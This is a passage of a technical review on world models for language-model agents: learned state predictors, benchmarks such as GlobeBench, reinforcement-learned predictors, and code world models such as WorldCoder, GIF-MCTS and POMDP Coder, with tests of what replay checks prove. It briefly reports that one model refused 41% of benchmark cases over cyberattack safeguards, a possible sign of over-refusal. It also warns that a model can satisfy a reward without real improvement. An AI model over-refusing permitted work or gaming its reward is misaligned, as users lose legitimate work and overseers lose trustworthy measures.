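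The 99% figures come from ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the predictor received a full description of the initial state, including facts that the agent couldn't see. It mostly had to apply the rules and keep track of changes. In TextWorld and WebShop, it had to infer hidden facts from the history or guess them, and its accuracy was much lower.

Memorized floor plans probably don't explain the ALFWorld result. Agents' success rates inside the predictor stayed close to those in the real game even when the layout changed or included new types of room.

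### Whole rollouts

To test rollouts, the team let seven agents act inside the fine-tuned predictors and then replayed their actions in the real environments. The team left out StableToolBench because its examples have only one step. The success rates below are averages over the seven agents.

| Environment | One-step accuracy (Qwen) | Success acting directly | Success when replayed (Qwen) | Consistency ratio (Qwen) | Consistency ratio (Llama) |
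|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The product rule can fail badly when its input is an exact-match score, as it does in TextWorld. By that rule, a one-step accuracy of 70.6% means that only half of two-step rollouts should be free of errors. Yet replayed action sequences succeeded 92% as often as direct play. Many of the supposed errors were probably differences in wording or in details that didn't affect the task.

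Replay tests only whether the actions work in the real environment, so a sequence can succeed even if the predictor got several states wrong. A consistency ratio of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the predicted states were right. The ratio also compares total success rates, not results on individual tasks, so the tasks solved directly and those solved by replay need not be the same. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.7% of ALFWorld tasks directly and 7.7% by replay, which gives a ratio of 1.00 even though the agent nearly always failed. The ratio can also exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 on SciWorld, at 1.07.

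A language model can predict success for actions that fail in the real environment. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task when the Qwen predictor simulated the game, but only 69.4% of those action sequences worked in the real game. Such errors matter when an agent uses a predictor to check a purchase before making it.

The averages also hide large differences between agents. On WebShop with the Qwen predictor, the ratio was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that weaker agents take odd actions that are rare in the training data. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had WebShop ratios of 0.58 and 0.61, which contradicts the researchers' claim that these stronger agents reliably exceed 90%.

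### What made rollouts more reliable

The biggest improvement came from supplying facts the predictor couldn't know. A WebShop search returns specific products and prices, which a model can't work out from general knowledge of shops. Starting rollouts with real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 56% to nearly 100%. This result covers only one agent in one environment, but it suggests that most of the drift came from invented search results rather than a poor understanding of how the shop works.

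Training on data from more agents had a less certain effect. One SciWorld predictor was trained on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 from each of four agents, including GPT-4o. With the mixed data, the average consistency ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for four other agents that had supplied no data to either predictor, but fell from 0.81 to 0.79 for the agents in the mixture.

The evidence is thin for the researchers' conclusion that diverse behavior is crucial. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 because its replayed success rose from 6.2% to 10.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse. Average replayed success across the four unseen agents barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. The reported average gives each agent's ratio equal weight, so a small gain in success by a very weak agent can raise it substantially. The main experiment's averages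 match average replayed success divided by average direct success. Calculated that way, the ratio here rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

The amount of data needed depended on the environment. Accuracy leveled off at about 20,000 trajectories in the three text games, but kept improving up to roughly 70,000 in WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly large enough for the text games, while larger models kept doing better in WebShop and StableToolBench. With only 1,000 trajectories per environment, training one predictor on several environments helped, except on StableToolBench. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) found that including similar past transitions in the prompt can also help predictors that keep learning during deployment.

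### Rewarding correct predictions

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every token of the next state alike, although a wrong account balance matters more than unusual wording. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the property researchers care about. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLVR-World*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ByteSized32 games. They first fine-tuned the model on answers from a stronger model, then rewarded correct predictions. One version rewarded only entirely correct predictions, and another used a reward designed for the structure of the games.

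| Predictor | Nothing changes | Something changes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Game-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, from the 2024 study | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly caught up with GPT-4 overall, mostly by getting better at recognizing when an action has no effect. The figures imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always returned the current state would score about 59% overall. That program would beat the model with the all-or-nothing reward but would be useless for planning. The comparison with GPT-4 also favors the small model, because the GPT-4 figures match the change-prediction condition, and GPT-4 had reached 59.9% on real changes when it predicted full states.

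Web pages gave a fairer test because the reward depended only on changes. The model had to list the page elements that an action would change, and each had to match exactly. Reinforcement learning raised the model's F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model found.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* trains a model to predict the meaning of the next state rather than its exact wording. The model reasons about an action, predicts the next state, and earns a reward if the prediction's embedding is close enough to the real state's. On ALFWorld, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. On τ²-bench, where predicted tool replies were scored by word overlap instead, it rose from 18.9% to 73.8%.

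A model can learn to satisfy a reward without getting much better at the task, so two people also judged 100 predictions per model on each benchmark without knowing which model had made them. They accepted a prediction if it contained everything critical to the task. Their verdicts confirmed most of the gain. Accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-bench, although the trained models scored 9 to 13 points lower than under the automatic measure.

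One of the paper's examples shows what closeness in meaning can miss. The agent needs a knife and is about to look at a countertop, where the trained model predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The guess is sensible, but the real countertop has two butter knives, no object listed as "knife" and no bowl. On τ²-bench, the researchers replaced the database values in tool replies with their data types so that the model wouldn't memorize customers' details. A correct prediction of a tool reply there shows that the model can predict the right fields, but not that it would get the customer's balance right.

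### Newer models on unfamiliar systems

Much stronger models have appeared since *From Word to World*. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 predictors on 1,632 cases from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each case, the model receives a history and a final action and predicts the environment's response. The researchers got the correct answers by executing the action in software. A program graded the predictions that it could clearly mark right or wrong, and a language model judged the rest.

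OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. The benchmark counts refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the cases, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It solved about 45% of the rest, though these may be easier than the ones it refused. There were 631 cases that no model solved.

Average accuracy across all models was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and the models had to predict only its output, but 5.1% when the action also changed something it didn't name. In the shop, for example, a refund names one order but might also change the customer's loyalty status. GPT-4 had similar trouble with indirect effects in 2024, so this seems to be a lasting weakness of predictors. Among the wrong answers, 53% contained at least one incorrect value, while 23% only left out fields or added ones that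 didn't belong.

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. About 60% of the cases involve indirect effects, meaning changes to things the action didn't name, and nearly all of these use long synthetic histories. Because length and indirect effects mostly occur together, it is unclear which of them makes the cases hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.5% of the 952 cases that combined indirect effects with evidence more than 40 turns back and, judging from its overall score, about 72% of the rest. The other models solved a median of 2.2% of those 952 cases. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, since the judge's verdicts matched the researchers' provisional ones on only 79% of 130 borderline answers.

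The fine-tuned predictors that reached 99% were trained on tens of thousands of runs in one text game and given its full initial state. The general-purpose models in GlobeBench had no such training on the systems they had to predict, so their scores don't contradict the 99%.

Training on many environments might close the gap. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest attempt among these studies. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. They trained the model first on raw interactions, then on examples of reasoning about the next state, and finally with reinforcement learning. They report that it beats leading general models on a benchmark the team built. In that benchmark, a language model compares each prediction with the real response and grades its format, factuality, consistency,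 realism and quality.

On GlobeBench, however, the smaller of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models came 15th of 20, with 14.5%. The two benchmarks measure different things, and a response can be realistic and well formatted but still contain the wrong number. GlobeBench also included newer competing models and left out the larger Qwen model. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, whose own specialized predictor came 19th, so they are unlikely to have been biased in its favor.

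### Letting the predictor look things up

The WebShop result suggests giving a predictor the facts it lacks, but a company's records are far too large to paste into a prompt. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the predictor search for the facts it needs. It can run up to six read-only queries on the real environment before it predicts the result of an action. To predict a refund, for example, it could look up the order, find the payment method and then read the policy for that method.

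The order of the queries matters because each answer can determine what to look up next. Li, Inan and colleagues analyze a case in which the fact a predictor needs lies at the end of D successive lookups, each pointing to one of K possible items. A predictor that reads one item at a time needs at most D + 1 reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance needs a number that grows in proportion to Kᴰ. With three lookups and ten possibilities each, the first predictor needs at most four reads, while the second may have to read most of the 1,000 possible paths to be reliable.

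The team tested the method on τ-bench, on a set of simulated everyday apps and on office tasks. An agent first acted inside the predictor, sometimes several times, and the researchers then measured how often the action sequence it chose succeeded in the real environment. On average, the success rate was 40 percentage points higher than with a predictor that answered in a single step from a fixed prompt, and 12 points higher than with the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model. Like the consistency ratio, these success rates are only indirect evidence that the predicted states were accurate.

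The benefit varied with the task. With one attempt on τ-bench's retail tasks, a Qwen agent succeeded 7.0% of the time with the predictor that answered in one go, 36.8% with Qwen-AgentWorld and 63.2% with the predictor that could look things up. On office tasks involving a single app, the last two led to almost equal success rates, 60.2% and 61.3%.

Lookups don't remove rollout drift, because they read the real environment, where none of the imagined actions has happened. After an imagined refund, the database still lists the order as delivered, so the predictor has to keep track of the refund itself. If it doesn't, it can make the double-refund mistake even though the data it reads is accurate. The method also requires safe read-only access to whatever is being predicted, and some things, such as a customer's intentions, can't be looked up this way.

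The predictor can also run short Python programs on what it finds. If an action replaces a phrase in a long document, the language model writes the replacement as code and returns the program's output instead of copying the document word by word. Removing this tool lowered success on all three benchmarks.

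## How does a language model write a world model as code?

A code world model has to cover every transition, and the agent keeps it, unlike the short program that the predictor described above writes for one awkward prediction and then discards. The language model rarely writes a correct program on the first attempt, so the systems in this literature all repeatedly test its drafts and return the errors to it.

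### The construction loop

The language model usually receives a prose description of the environment and a set of recorded transitions. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended. Some systems start with less. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, give their agent only a goal such as "win the game" and let it collect the records by acting in the environment.

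The program has to give a planner the initial state, the legal actions, the next state, the reward and a test for whether the episode is over. For the shop, the initial state is the database when the conversation opens, the legal actions include the two tools, and the reward might be 1 if the customer gets the right refund. Systems divide these parts differently. Dainese and colleagues ask the language model for a single function that returns the next state, the reward and an end-of-episode signal. Tang, Key and Ellis keep the reward in a separate function, so a new goal doesn't require a new transition function. Lehrach and colleagues supply the initial state themselves and have the language model write the rest.

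Suppose the language model has read that the shop refunds the price of goods returned within 30 days. Its first draft might be:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

def next_state(state, action):
    new = deepcopy(state)
    order = new["order"]
    if action == "refund" and order["days_since_delivery"] <= 30:
        order["status"] = "refunded"
        new["paid_to_card"] += order["price"]
    return new
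```

A test program then runs the draft on every recorded transition. One of the records is a $40 order paid for with a gift card, and the test fails:

```
action:     refund
recorded:   store_credit 40, paid_to_card 0
predicted:  store_credit 0,  paid_to_card 40
```

The language model receives its own code together with this error and writes a revision:

```python
    if action == "refund" and order["days_since_delivery"] <= 30:
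        order["status"] = "refunded"
        gift = order["paid_with"] == "gift_card"
        new["store_credit" if gift else "paid_to_card"] += order["price"]
```

The tests then run again on all the records, because a correction for one case can break another. The loop ends when every test passes or when it reaches the limit on language-model calls. The revised function would still issue two refunds if someone requested the same refund twice. The tests can detect this error only if the records include such a request, so passing them may not be enough.

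Once the program passes, the agent hands it over to a planner.

### WorldCoder and the preference for reachable rewards

An agent that gathers its own records has to decide which actions to try. At the start it has seen no reward, so a program that predicts no reward anywhere fits all its records but gives a planner no basis for choosing between actions. WorldCoder avoids this by requiring a program both to reproduce every recorded transition and to imply that some sequence of actions leads from the initial state to a positive reward. Tang, Key and Ellis call the second requirement optimism.

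The paper's example is the goal "open the door with the key" for an agent that hasn't found the key yet. Optimism requires the language model to write a reward function under which the agent could earn a reward, perhaps by touching the key. The agent then plans to touch the key and does so. If it receives no reward, the new record contradicts the program and the language model has to revise it, but the agent now has the key.

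The paper proves that the agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach the goal. D is the most steps that the shortest route between any two states can take. K measures how many independent facts the records can contain. More precisely, it is the size of the largest set of records in which, for each record, some allowed program explains all the others but not that one. Each failed plan produces a record that the current program gets wrong. There can be at most K such records, and each takes at most D actions to find. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions.

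The theorem assumes a perfect planner, a true program among the candidates, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both requirements. The bound is also of little use if the candidates include all Python programs. For any set of consistent records, someone can write a program with a special exception for just one of them, so K becomes as large as the number of situations the agent could meet. The bound is useful only if the language model in practice proposes a much narrower range of programs, which seems likely, but the proof does not cover this.

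Tang and colleagues tested the agent using GPT-4 to write the code. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent built a working world model during its first 50 actions and then solved levels with more boxes than it had trained on. Reinforcement learning with neural networks took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. An agent that used GPT-4 to directly choose moves solved about 15% of basic levels. Building the world model used about 400,000 tokens and cost about $15, and further moves required no calls to GPT-4. The agent couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, which the researchers attribute to the planner and not to the world model.

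The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because GPT-4's training data certainly included material about Sokoban. As a partial check, the team added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. The agent learned that rule too and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. Simple recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, though most of the game was still familiar.

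Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where random moves often earn some reward. It mattered more in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "pick up the red box". The agent played five of these worlds in sequence, revising its program for each new one. It had to experiment with keys and doors when a world introduced them, but when only the instruction changed, it could often succeed at once by writing a new reward function. Without the programs from earlier worlds, the agent solved the harder worlds only if it used optimism. Asking GPT-4 for a new reward function without requiring that the reward be reachable worked surprisingly badly, because nothing corrected its mistakes.

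In ALFWorld, the household game, the agent never earned a reward without optimism. With it, the agent typically solved a task in its first episode after about 20 exploratory steps, then made small corrections to its program, such as adding a rule against taking things out of a closed container. The final program had more than 250 lines. The researchers also gave the agent partial credit for states whose description shared words with the goal, so optimism alone doesn't explain the agent's success.

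### GIF-MCTS and the search over programs

If a draft has several errors, it is unclear whether to keep repairing it or start again. Dainese and colleagues treat this as a search problem and apply Monte Carlo tree search to the writing of the program. Each node in the tree is a draft, and each branch is one of three edits:

- Generate keeps the first few lines of a draft and asks the language model to write the rest afresh.
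- Improve supplies the whole draft with one transition that it predicted wrongly, and asks for an explanation and a correction.
- Fix supplies a draft that crashed, together with the error message.

GIF-MCTS (Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search) values each draft by its accuracy on the recorded transitions. A draft that crashes has an accuracy of zero, so the search would normally abandon it, even if the only fault were a missing bracket. The method therefore gives a crashing draft a temporary value and allows up to three attempts to fix it.

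The team built a benchmark of 18 standard reinforcement-learning environments, each with a prose description and most with ten recorded episodes. Some environments have discrete actions, such as left or right, and others have continuous ones, such as the force on each joint of a simulated robot. The table compares GIF-MCTS with the team's own version of WorldCoder's program search. The planning score is 0 for random actions and 1 for the same planner using the true environment.

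| Language model and method | Calls | Accuracy, discrete | Planning score, discrete | Accuracy, continuous | Planning score, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder | 50 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

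The accuracy scores make the continuous results look better than they are, because they give equal weight to the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode signal. A program that got only the end-of-episode signal right would score 0.33. The advantage over WorldCoder is also small in several columns, and the GPT-4 Turbo results come from a single run. Dainese and colleagues attribute the advantage to greater variety among the programs tried, because WorldCoder keeps revising complete programs that all descend from one first draft.

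A more convincing result comes from a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game with a manual that explains which weapon defeats which monster. With 10 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS wrote a program with an accuracy of 0.71 and a planning score of 0.31. With 50 calls, both reached 1.00. WorldCoder's method, also with 50 calls, got an accuracy of 0.64 but a planning score of −0.06, slightly worse than random moves. Across the experiments, planning scores matched accuracy only when the program was flawless. The researchers often traced the gap to how programs handled the ends of episodes. Winning states are rare in the records, so a program can fail to identify them and still be fairly accurate, but a planner using that program can't tell which actions lead to a win.

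The paper also claims that its programs run four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model that predicts each state. If one prediction from a language model takes a second, a search that needs 10,000 predictions for one move would take nearly three hours with the language model and at most a second with the program. This speedup does not include the time needed to write the program. The exact ratio will vary with the language model and the environment, but even a much smaller one would make some deep searches practical that would be too slow with the language model.

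### Games with hidden cards

Both systems assume that the agent sees the full state and that each action has one possible result, but neither assumption holds in poker. Lehrach and colleagues dropped both assumptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write models of ten two-player games from their rules and five recorded plays of each. Five of the ten games hide information from the players. The team invented four of the games, two with hidden information and two without, so that the language model couldn't have seen code for them.

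The program treats chance as another player. Dealing a card or rolling a die is a move by this player, and the program lists the possible moves with their probabilities. All the other functions are deterministic, so the tests can still require an exact match. For example, if the recorded move is dealing a queen, only one next state is correct. In the shop, an order lookup that sometimes times out would become a chance move, either "reply" or "time-out", followed by a predictable result.

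A planner needs a complete state to start from, but hidden cards leave part of the state unknown. The language model therefore also writes the history-sampling function, which returns one possible history, including the deal and the opponent's moves. The test replays that history in the code world model and checks that it produces exactly the observations the player received. A history that passes is possible under the program's rules but not necessarily likely. For example, the function might assign a weak hand as often as a strong one to an opponent who has raised repeatedly.

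The planner is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that samples a new possible history for each simulation. It pools the results for all situations that the player can't tell apart, so its choice of move never depends on cards the player hasn't seen.

For the five games without hidden information, the programs passed every test on new games, except in backgammon, where they passed 99.9%. The language model needed between 2 and 17 calls on average. The results for the other five games varied more. The last column shows a harder condition, in which the recorded games never reveal the hidden cards, even after play ends.

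| Game | Transition tests passed | Hidden histories correct | Calls | Hidden histories correct, cards never revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 | 97.1% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 | 95.2% |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 | 67.4% |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 | 82.1% |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 | 9.5% |

The world model for gin rummy was still wrong about a quarter of the time after the full budget of 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. Gin rummy is well known and Quadranto is new, so the complexity of the rules seems to matter more than whether they were in the language model's training data.

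When the hidden cards are never revealed, the tests can check only that the program runs and that its invented histories reproduce what the player saw, not whether the hidden states are correct. A program could pass these tests with hidden rules quite unlike the real ones. The written rules of the game are the main safeguard against this.

### How well did the game programs play?

The team then had the planner play against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly from the same rules and recorded games. In the seven games that end in a win, draw or loss, each pair played 200 times. A player who attempted an illegal move forfeited.

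| Game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins by Gemini's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand of war (new) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

The paper reports that the method beats or matches Gemini in nine of the ten games, but not all of the wins are evidence of better strategy. In Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe, the planner outplayed a language model that nearly always made legal moves. In backgammon and generalized chess, Gemini almost never finished a game. The software didn't show players which moves were legal, so Gemini had to work them out, while the planner had a function that listed them. The wins in these two games show only that code helps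 an agent follow the rules. A list of legal moves might have helped Gemini a lot, and newer models would presumably forfeit less.

The problem is clearest in gin rummy, where the planner won by a large margin on points because Gemini forfeited about 99% of the games. Against a player that picked legal moves at random, the planner lost on average, entirely because of its own forfeits. In Hand of war, 50 of the planner's 118 losses were also forfeits. The planner's success was clearer in bargaining, where its average payoff was about 8.9 to Gemini's 4.0. Results in Leduc poker varied too much to show which was better.

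The team also played a planner using each written program against a planner using the game's true code. The paper reports that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information. Its detailed results contradict this for backgammon, where the planner with the written program won only 15 of 200 games, even though the program had passed 99.9% of its tests. The remaining errors could have contributed to the losses because each move depends on thousands of predictions, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

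Lehrach and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the search. First, they had the language model write a function that estimates how good a position is, so that the planner didn't have to play each one out at random. This helped in generalized tic-tac-toe and bargaining but not in the other games. Second, they trained a small neural network for 10 million steps of play inside the program, so that it could choose moves without searching. The network usually lost to the planner in games without hidden information, but it won two of the four matchups in games with hidden information, which suggests that searching over guessed cards has weaknesses.

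### Programs that contain chance

An environment doesn't always reveal which random event occurred. A robot's camera may miss an object that is in plain view, and the record shows only that the robot saw nothing. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, have the language model write probabilistic programs, which can draw random values as they run. In their system, POMDP Coder, four short programs describe the possible initial states, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. For the unreliable order lookup, an observation program could be:

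```python
def observe_lookup(order):
    if sample(Bernoulli(0.35)):       # 35% of lookups time out
        return "time-out"
    return order
```

Exact match can't test such a program, because a correct one will often produce a different result from the one on record. The team instead measures coverage, the share of recorded outcomes that the program could have produced. In practice, the test runs the program many times and counts a failure if the recorded outcome never appears. For example, an agent that has seen both time-outs and replies will reject a program that allows only replies.

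Coverage does not measure how likely an outcome is. If the 0.35 above were 0.90, the program would still pass, but a planner using it might avoid a tool that works most of the time. A program that allows every outcome in every state would get a perfect coverage score. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were sometimes too broad, but found that stricter measures led to more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback.

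During play, POMDP Coder keeps a large sample of possible states and discards those that don't fit what the agent observes. In two classic puzzles and five grid worlds, it matched or beat all the alternatives, including a language model that chose actions directly. The language model often got stuck in loops, even though its prompt contained examples of collisions with walls. POMDP Coder needed to learn from both ten human demonstrations and its own experience. With demonstrations alone, it walked into lava, because no demonstrator had done so. With only its own experience, it could fail to discover that a key opens a door.

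Curtis and colleagues also had a robot dog search for an apple in a room and in a large lobby. The program learned from the demonstrations that the apple was always on a certain type of furniture, so the robot searched there first. Like Lehrach's team in their easier condition, they assume that the agent learns the hidden facts afterwards. This assumption is easy to meet in the apple search, which ends when the robot finds the apple, but in the shop the agent may never learn why a customer gave up.

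PoE-World (2025) makes a different choice about structure. Instead of one long program, it uses many small ones, each of which gives a probability for some part of what happens next. It multiplies these predictions, with a weight for each program:

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p₁(s′ | s, a)^w₁ × p₂(s′ | s, a)^w₂ × …

Suppose one program gives a time-out a probability of 90% and another has no information and gives it 50%. With equal weights of 1, the products are 0.45 for a time-out and 0.05 for a reply, so the probability of a time-out is still 90% after rescaling. A program can therefore cover just one rule while other programs cover the rest. A rule that turns out to be useless can get a weight close to zero, and the other rules don't need to be rewritten.

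### Planning languages

Python allows a language model to write almost anything, including functions that crash or never finish. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced earlier, is much more restricted, because it allows only conditions and effects:

```
(:action refund-to-credit
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (and (delivered ?o) (in-window ?o)
                     (paid-by-gift-card ?o))
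  :effect (and (refunded ?o) (not (delivered ?o))
               (owed-as-credit ?o)))
```

In this format, the rule against refunding twice requires almost nothing extra, because the refund action removes the fact it requires. Classical planners can also use the format to search much further ahead than a planner that can only run the model and look at the result.

Restricting the model to PDDL means that someone has to choose the facts, such as "in-window", and something has to work out from the real database whether they hold. Dainese and colleagues note that PDDL plans usually consist of high-level actions, so the agent needs a separate controller to carry them out. Tang and colleagues argue that programs will not work as world models in general until they can use a full programming language. A shop with a few dozen clear rules may not need that generality. Li and colleagues describe another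 restricted system, AutoWebWorld, which represents a website as a fixed list of states and the moves between them.

A system can also combine the two levels. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, which learns reusable high-level concepts from experience and plans with them. Its predecessors relied on people to supply these concepts. The paper reports that, in grid worlds and games such as Sokoban, TheoryCoder-2 needed significantly less experience than both WorldCoder and language-model agents that construct a classical planning model.

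### The cost of writing the program

Running the program takes little compute, but writing it may take much more. The programs for the games above took between 2 and 500 calls to a large model, and each call can include the whole program, the rules and several failed tests. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that large coding models fit on a workstation or a consumer graphics card. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* instead aims to teach small models to write the programs. The compute needed for writing matters little when an agent uses the same environment thousands of times, but it matters more when every task brings a new environment, because the agent may finish before the program has saved as much compute as it took to write.

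### What the environment has to provide

Every system here starts from observations that someone has already turned into symbols. WorldCoder receives a list of objects with names, positions and properties, and its designers converted ALFWorld into that form. Curtis and colleagues define the state, action and observation types by hand and use an object detector to turn the robot's camera images into named objects. Lehrach and colleagues supply each game's states as structured records. The shop's database is already in symbolic form, with a field for the payment method. A web page or a photograph of a damaged parcel would need to be converted first, and an error in reading it would make a correct program give wrong answers.

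The rules must also be short enough to write down. The rules for a refund fit in a few lines, but simulating the movement of a human body takes much more code. In the 18-environment benchmark, Llama 3 never produced a program that would run for the two humanoid robots, though GPT-4 did. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting such programs call an existing physics simulator, so that the language model would only have to write the task-specific parts.

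Customers are harder to model because nobody has a simulator of them that the program could call. The program could treat the customer as a player who accepts the store credit, asks for a manager or leaves, with a probability for each. Someone would have to choose those categories and estimate the probabilities from old conversations, and a customer who offers to exchange the goods instead would not fit any of the categories.

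## What does it prove when a code world model passes its tests?

The systems in the previous section give a program to a planner once it passes an acceptance test. This is usually a replay test, which checks the program against recorded transitions and usually requires a score of 100%. How much a perfect score proves depends on whether the claim is that the program runs, that it matches the recorded transitions, that it is correct in every state a planner will visit, or that it represents the right situation.

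### Which check supports which claim

The revised refund function in the previous section would still refund the same order twice. Running it on a few orders shows only that it returns a record without crashing. A replay test shows only that it matches the recorded transitions, which may not include a repeated request.

A property test can find the double refund without such a record. The shop states a rule that must always hold, such as "refunds on an order never exceed its price". A test program then generates thousands of orders and action sequences, including cases missing from the records, and looks for a violation. Property tests only catch violations of the rules someone thought to state, so this one would miss the first draft's mistake of paying a gift-card refund to a bank card, because the amount is still $40.

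An exhaustive check compares the program with the environment in every reachable state. Formal verification proves a property of the code by logic, without running each case. Either can support the claim that the program is right in every state a planner will visit, at least for the states and properties it covers. Neither shows that the program represents the right situation. If a shop makes an exception for faulty goods and nobody told the language model, the program can match its description exactly and still be wrong about the shop. The best way to check for this is to have someone who knows the shop read the program.

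The other two forms of world model have weaker equivalents of these checks.

| Check | Code world model | Predicted states | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The program returns a valid state | The prediction is a valid record | The agent issues a valid command |
| Replay | The program matches the records | The same, but another run may differ | Records can test only the choice of action |
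| Property tests | No violation on generated cases | A filter can reject each bad prediction as it appears | Consistency tests, such as comparing two taxi routes to one intersection |
| Exhaustive or formal checking | Correct in every state covered | No practical equivalent for a large model | At best, estimating every transition from the agent's choices between goals |
| Human review | A reviewer reads the rules | A reviewer reads single predictions | A reviewer watches what the agent does |

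### Small games in which passing was enough

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín tests whether a program that matches recorded games is also correct in the states a planner reaches. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family wrote programs to simulate board games, using the rules and records of about 40 games played with random moves. The same games served as the acceptance test.

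Across three games and two sizes of language model, 23 of 30 programs passed their tests, and those 23 were also right in practically every position that their planner visited. Accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points between the test games and the planner's positions. Aguilar Martín checked one tic-tac-toe program exhaustively and found no errors that could affect a planner in any of the 5,478 reachable states or 16,167 transitions.

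A replay test can be enough when the game is small and the language model has all the rules, because forty random games seem to exercise every rule that matters. But only the tic-tac-toe result is a proof. One of the other games has more than 3 million reachable states, and checking them all would take a lot of compute.

### One missing rule

The test will miss an important error only if the rule involved is rare in random play but common in good play. Such rules were hard to find. Among six candidate rules from Connect Four and a small chess variant, every one that strongly affected play also decided at least 12% of random games.

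Aguilar Martín therefore built one into the chess variant, a 5×5 game invented by Lehrach's team. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would end in a draw. The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. The paper says it decides about half of the games between competent planners. That looks too high, because only 28% to 43% of such games reached the move limit in the paper's own measurements. Even so, the rule applies far more often in games between good players than in random games.

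In the main experiment, a planner whose program lacked the rule played an opponent that used the true game. The fair baseline is the win rate when both sides use the true game, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Program | Who wrote it | Passed the test | Win rate | Fair baseline | Play cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | By hand | Not applicable | 0.404 | 0.495 | 0.091 |
| Rule missing | GPT-5.4-mini | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.499 | 0.154 |
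| Complete rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.024 |

The headline figure of 0.404 comes from a hand-written program that differs from the true game only in the missing rule. Programs the language model wrote with the same omission passed with 100% transition accuracy, but the hand-written program was used in their place so that no other mistake could affect the result. The comparison used 4,800 games, and the 95% interval for the drop in playing performance is 0.065 to 0.117. The language model's programs lost more often, presumably because they had other small faults. Even with complete rules and a perfect test score, they did slightly worse than the baseline.

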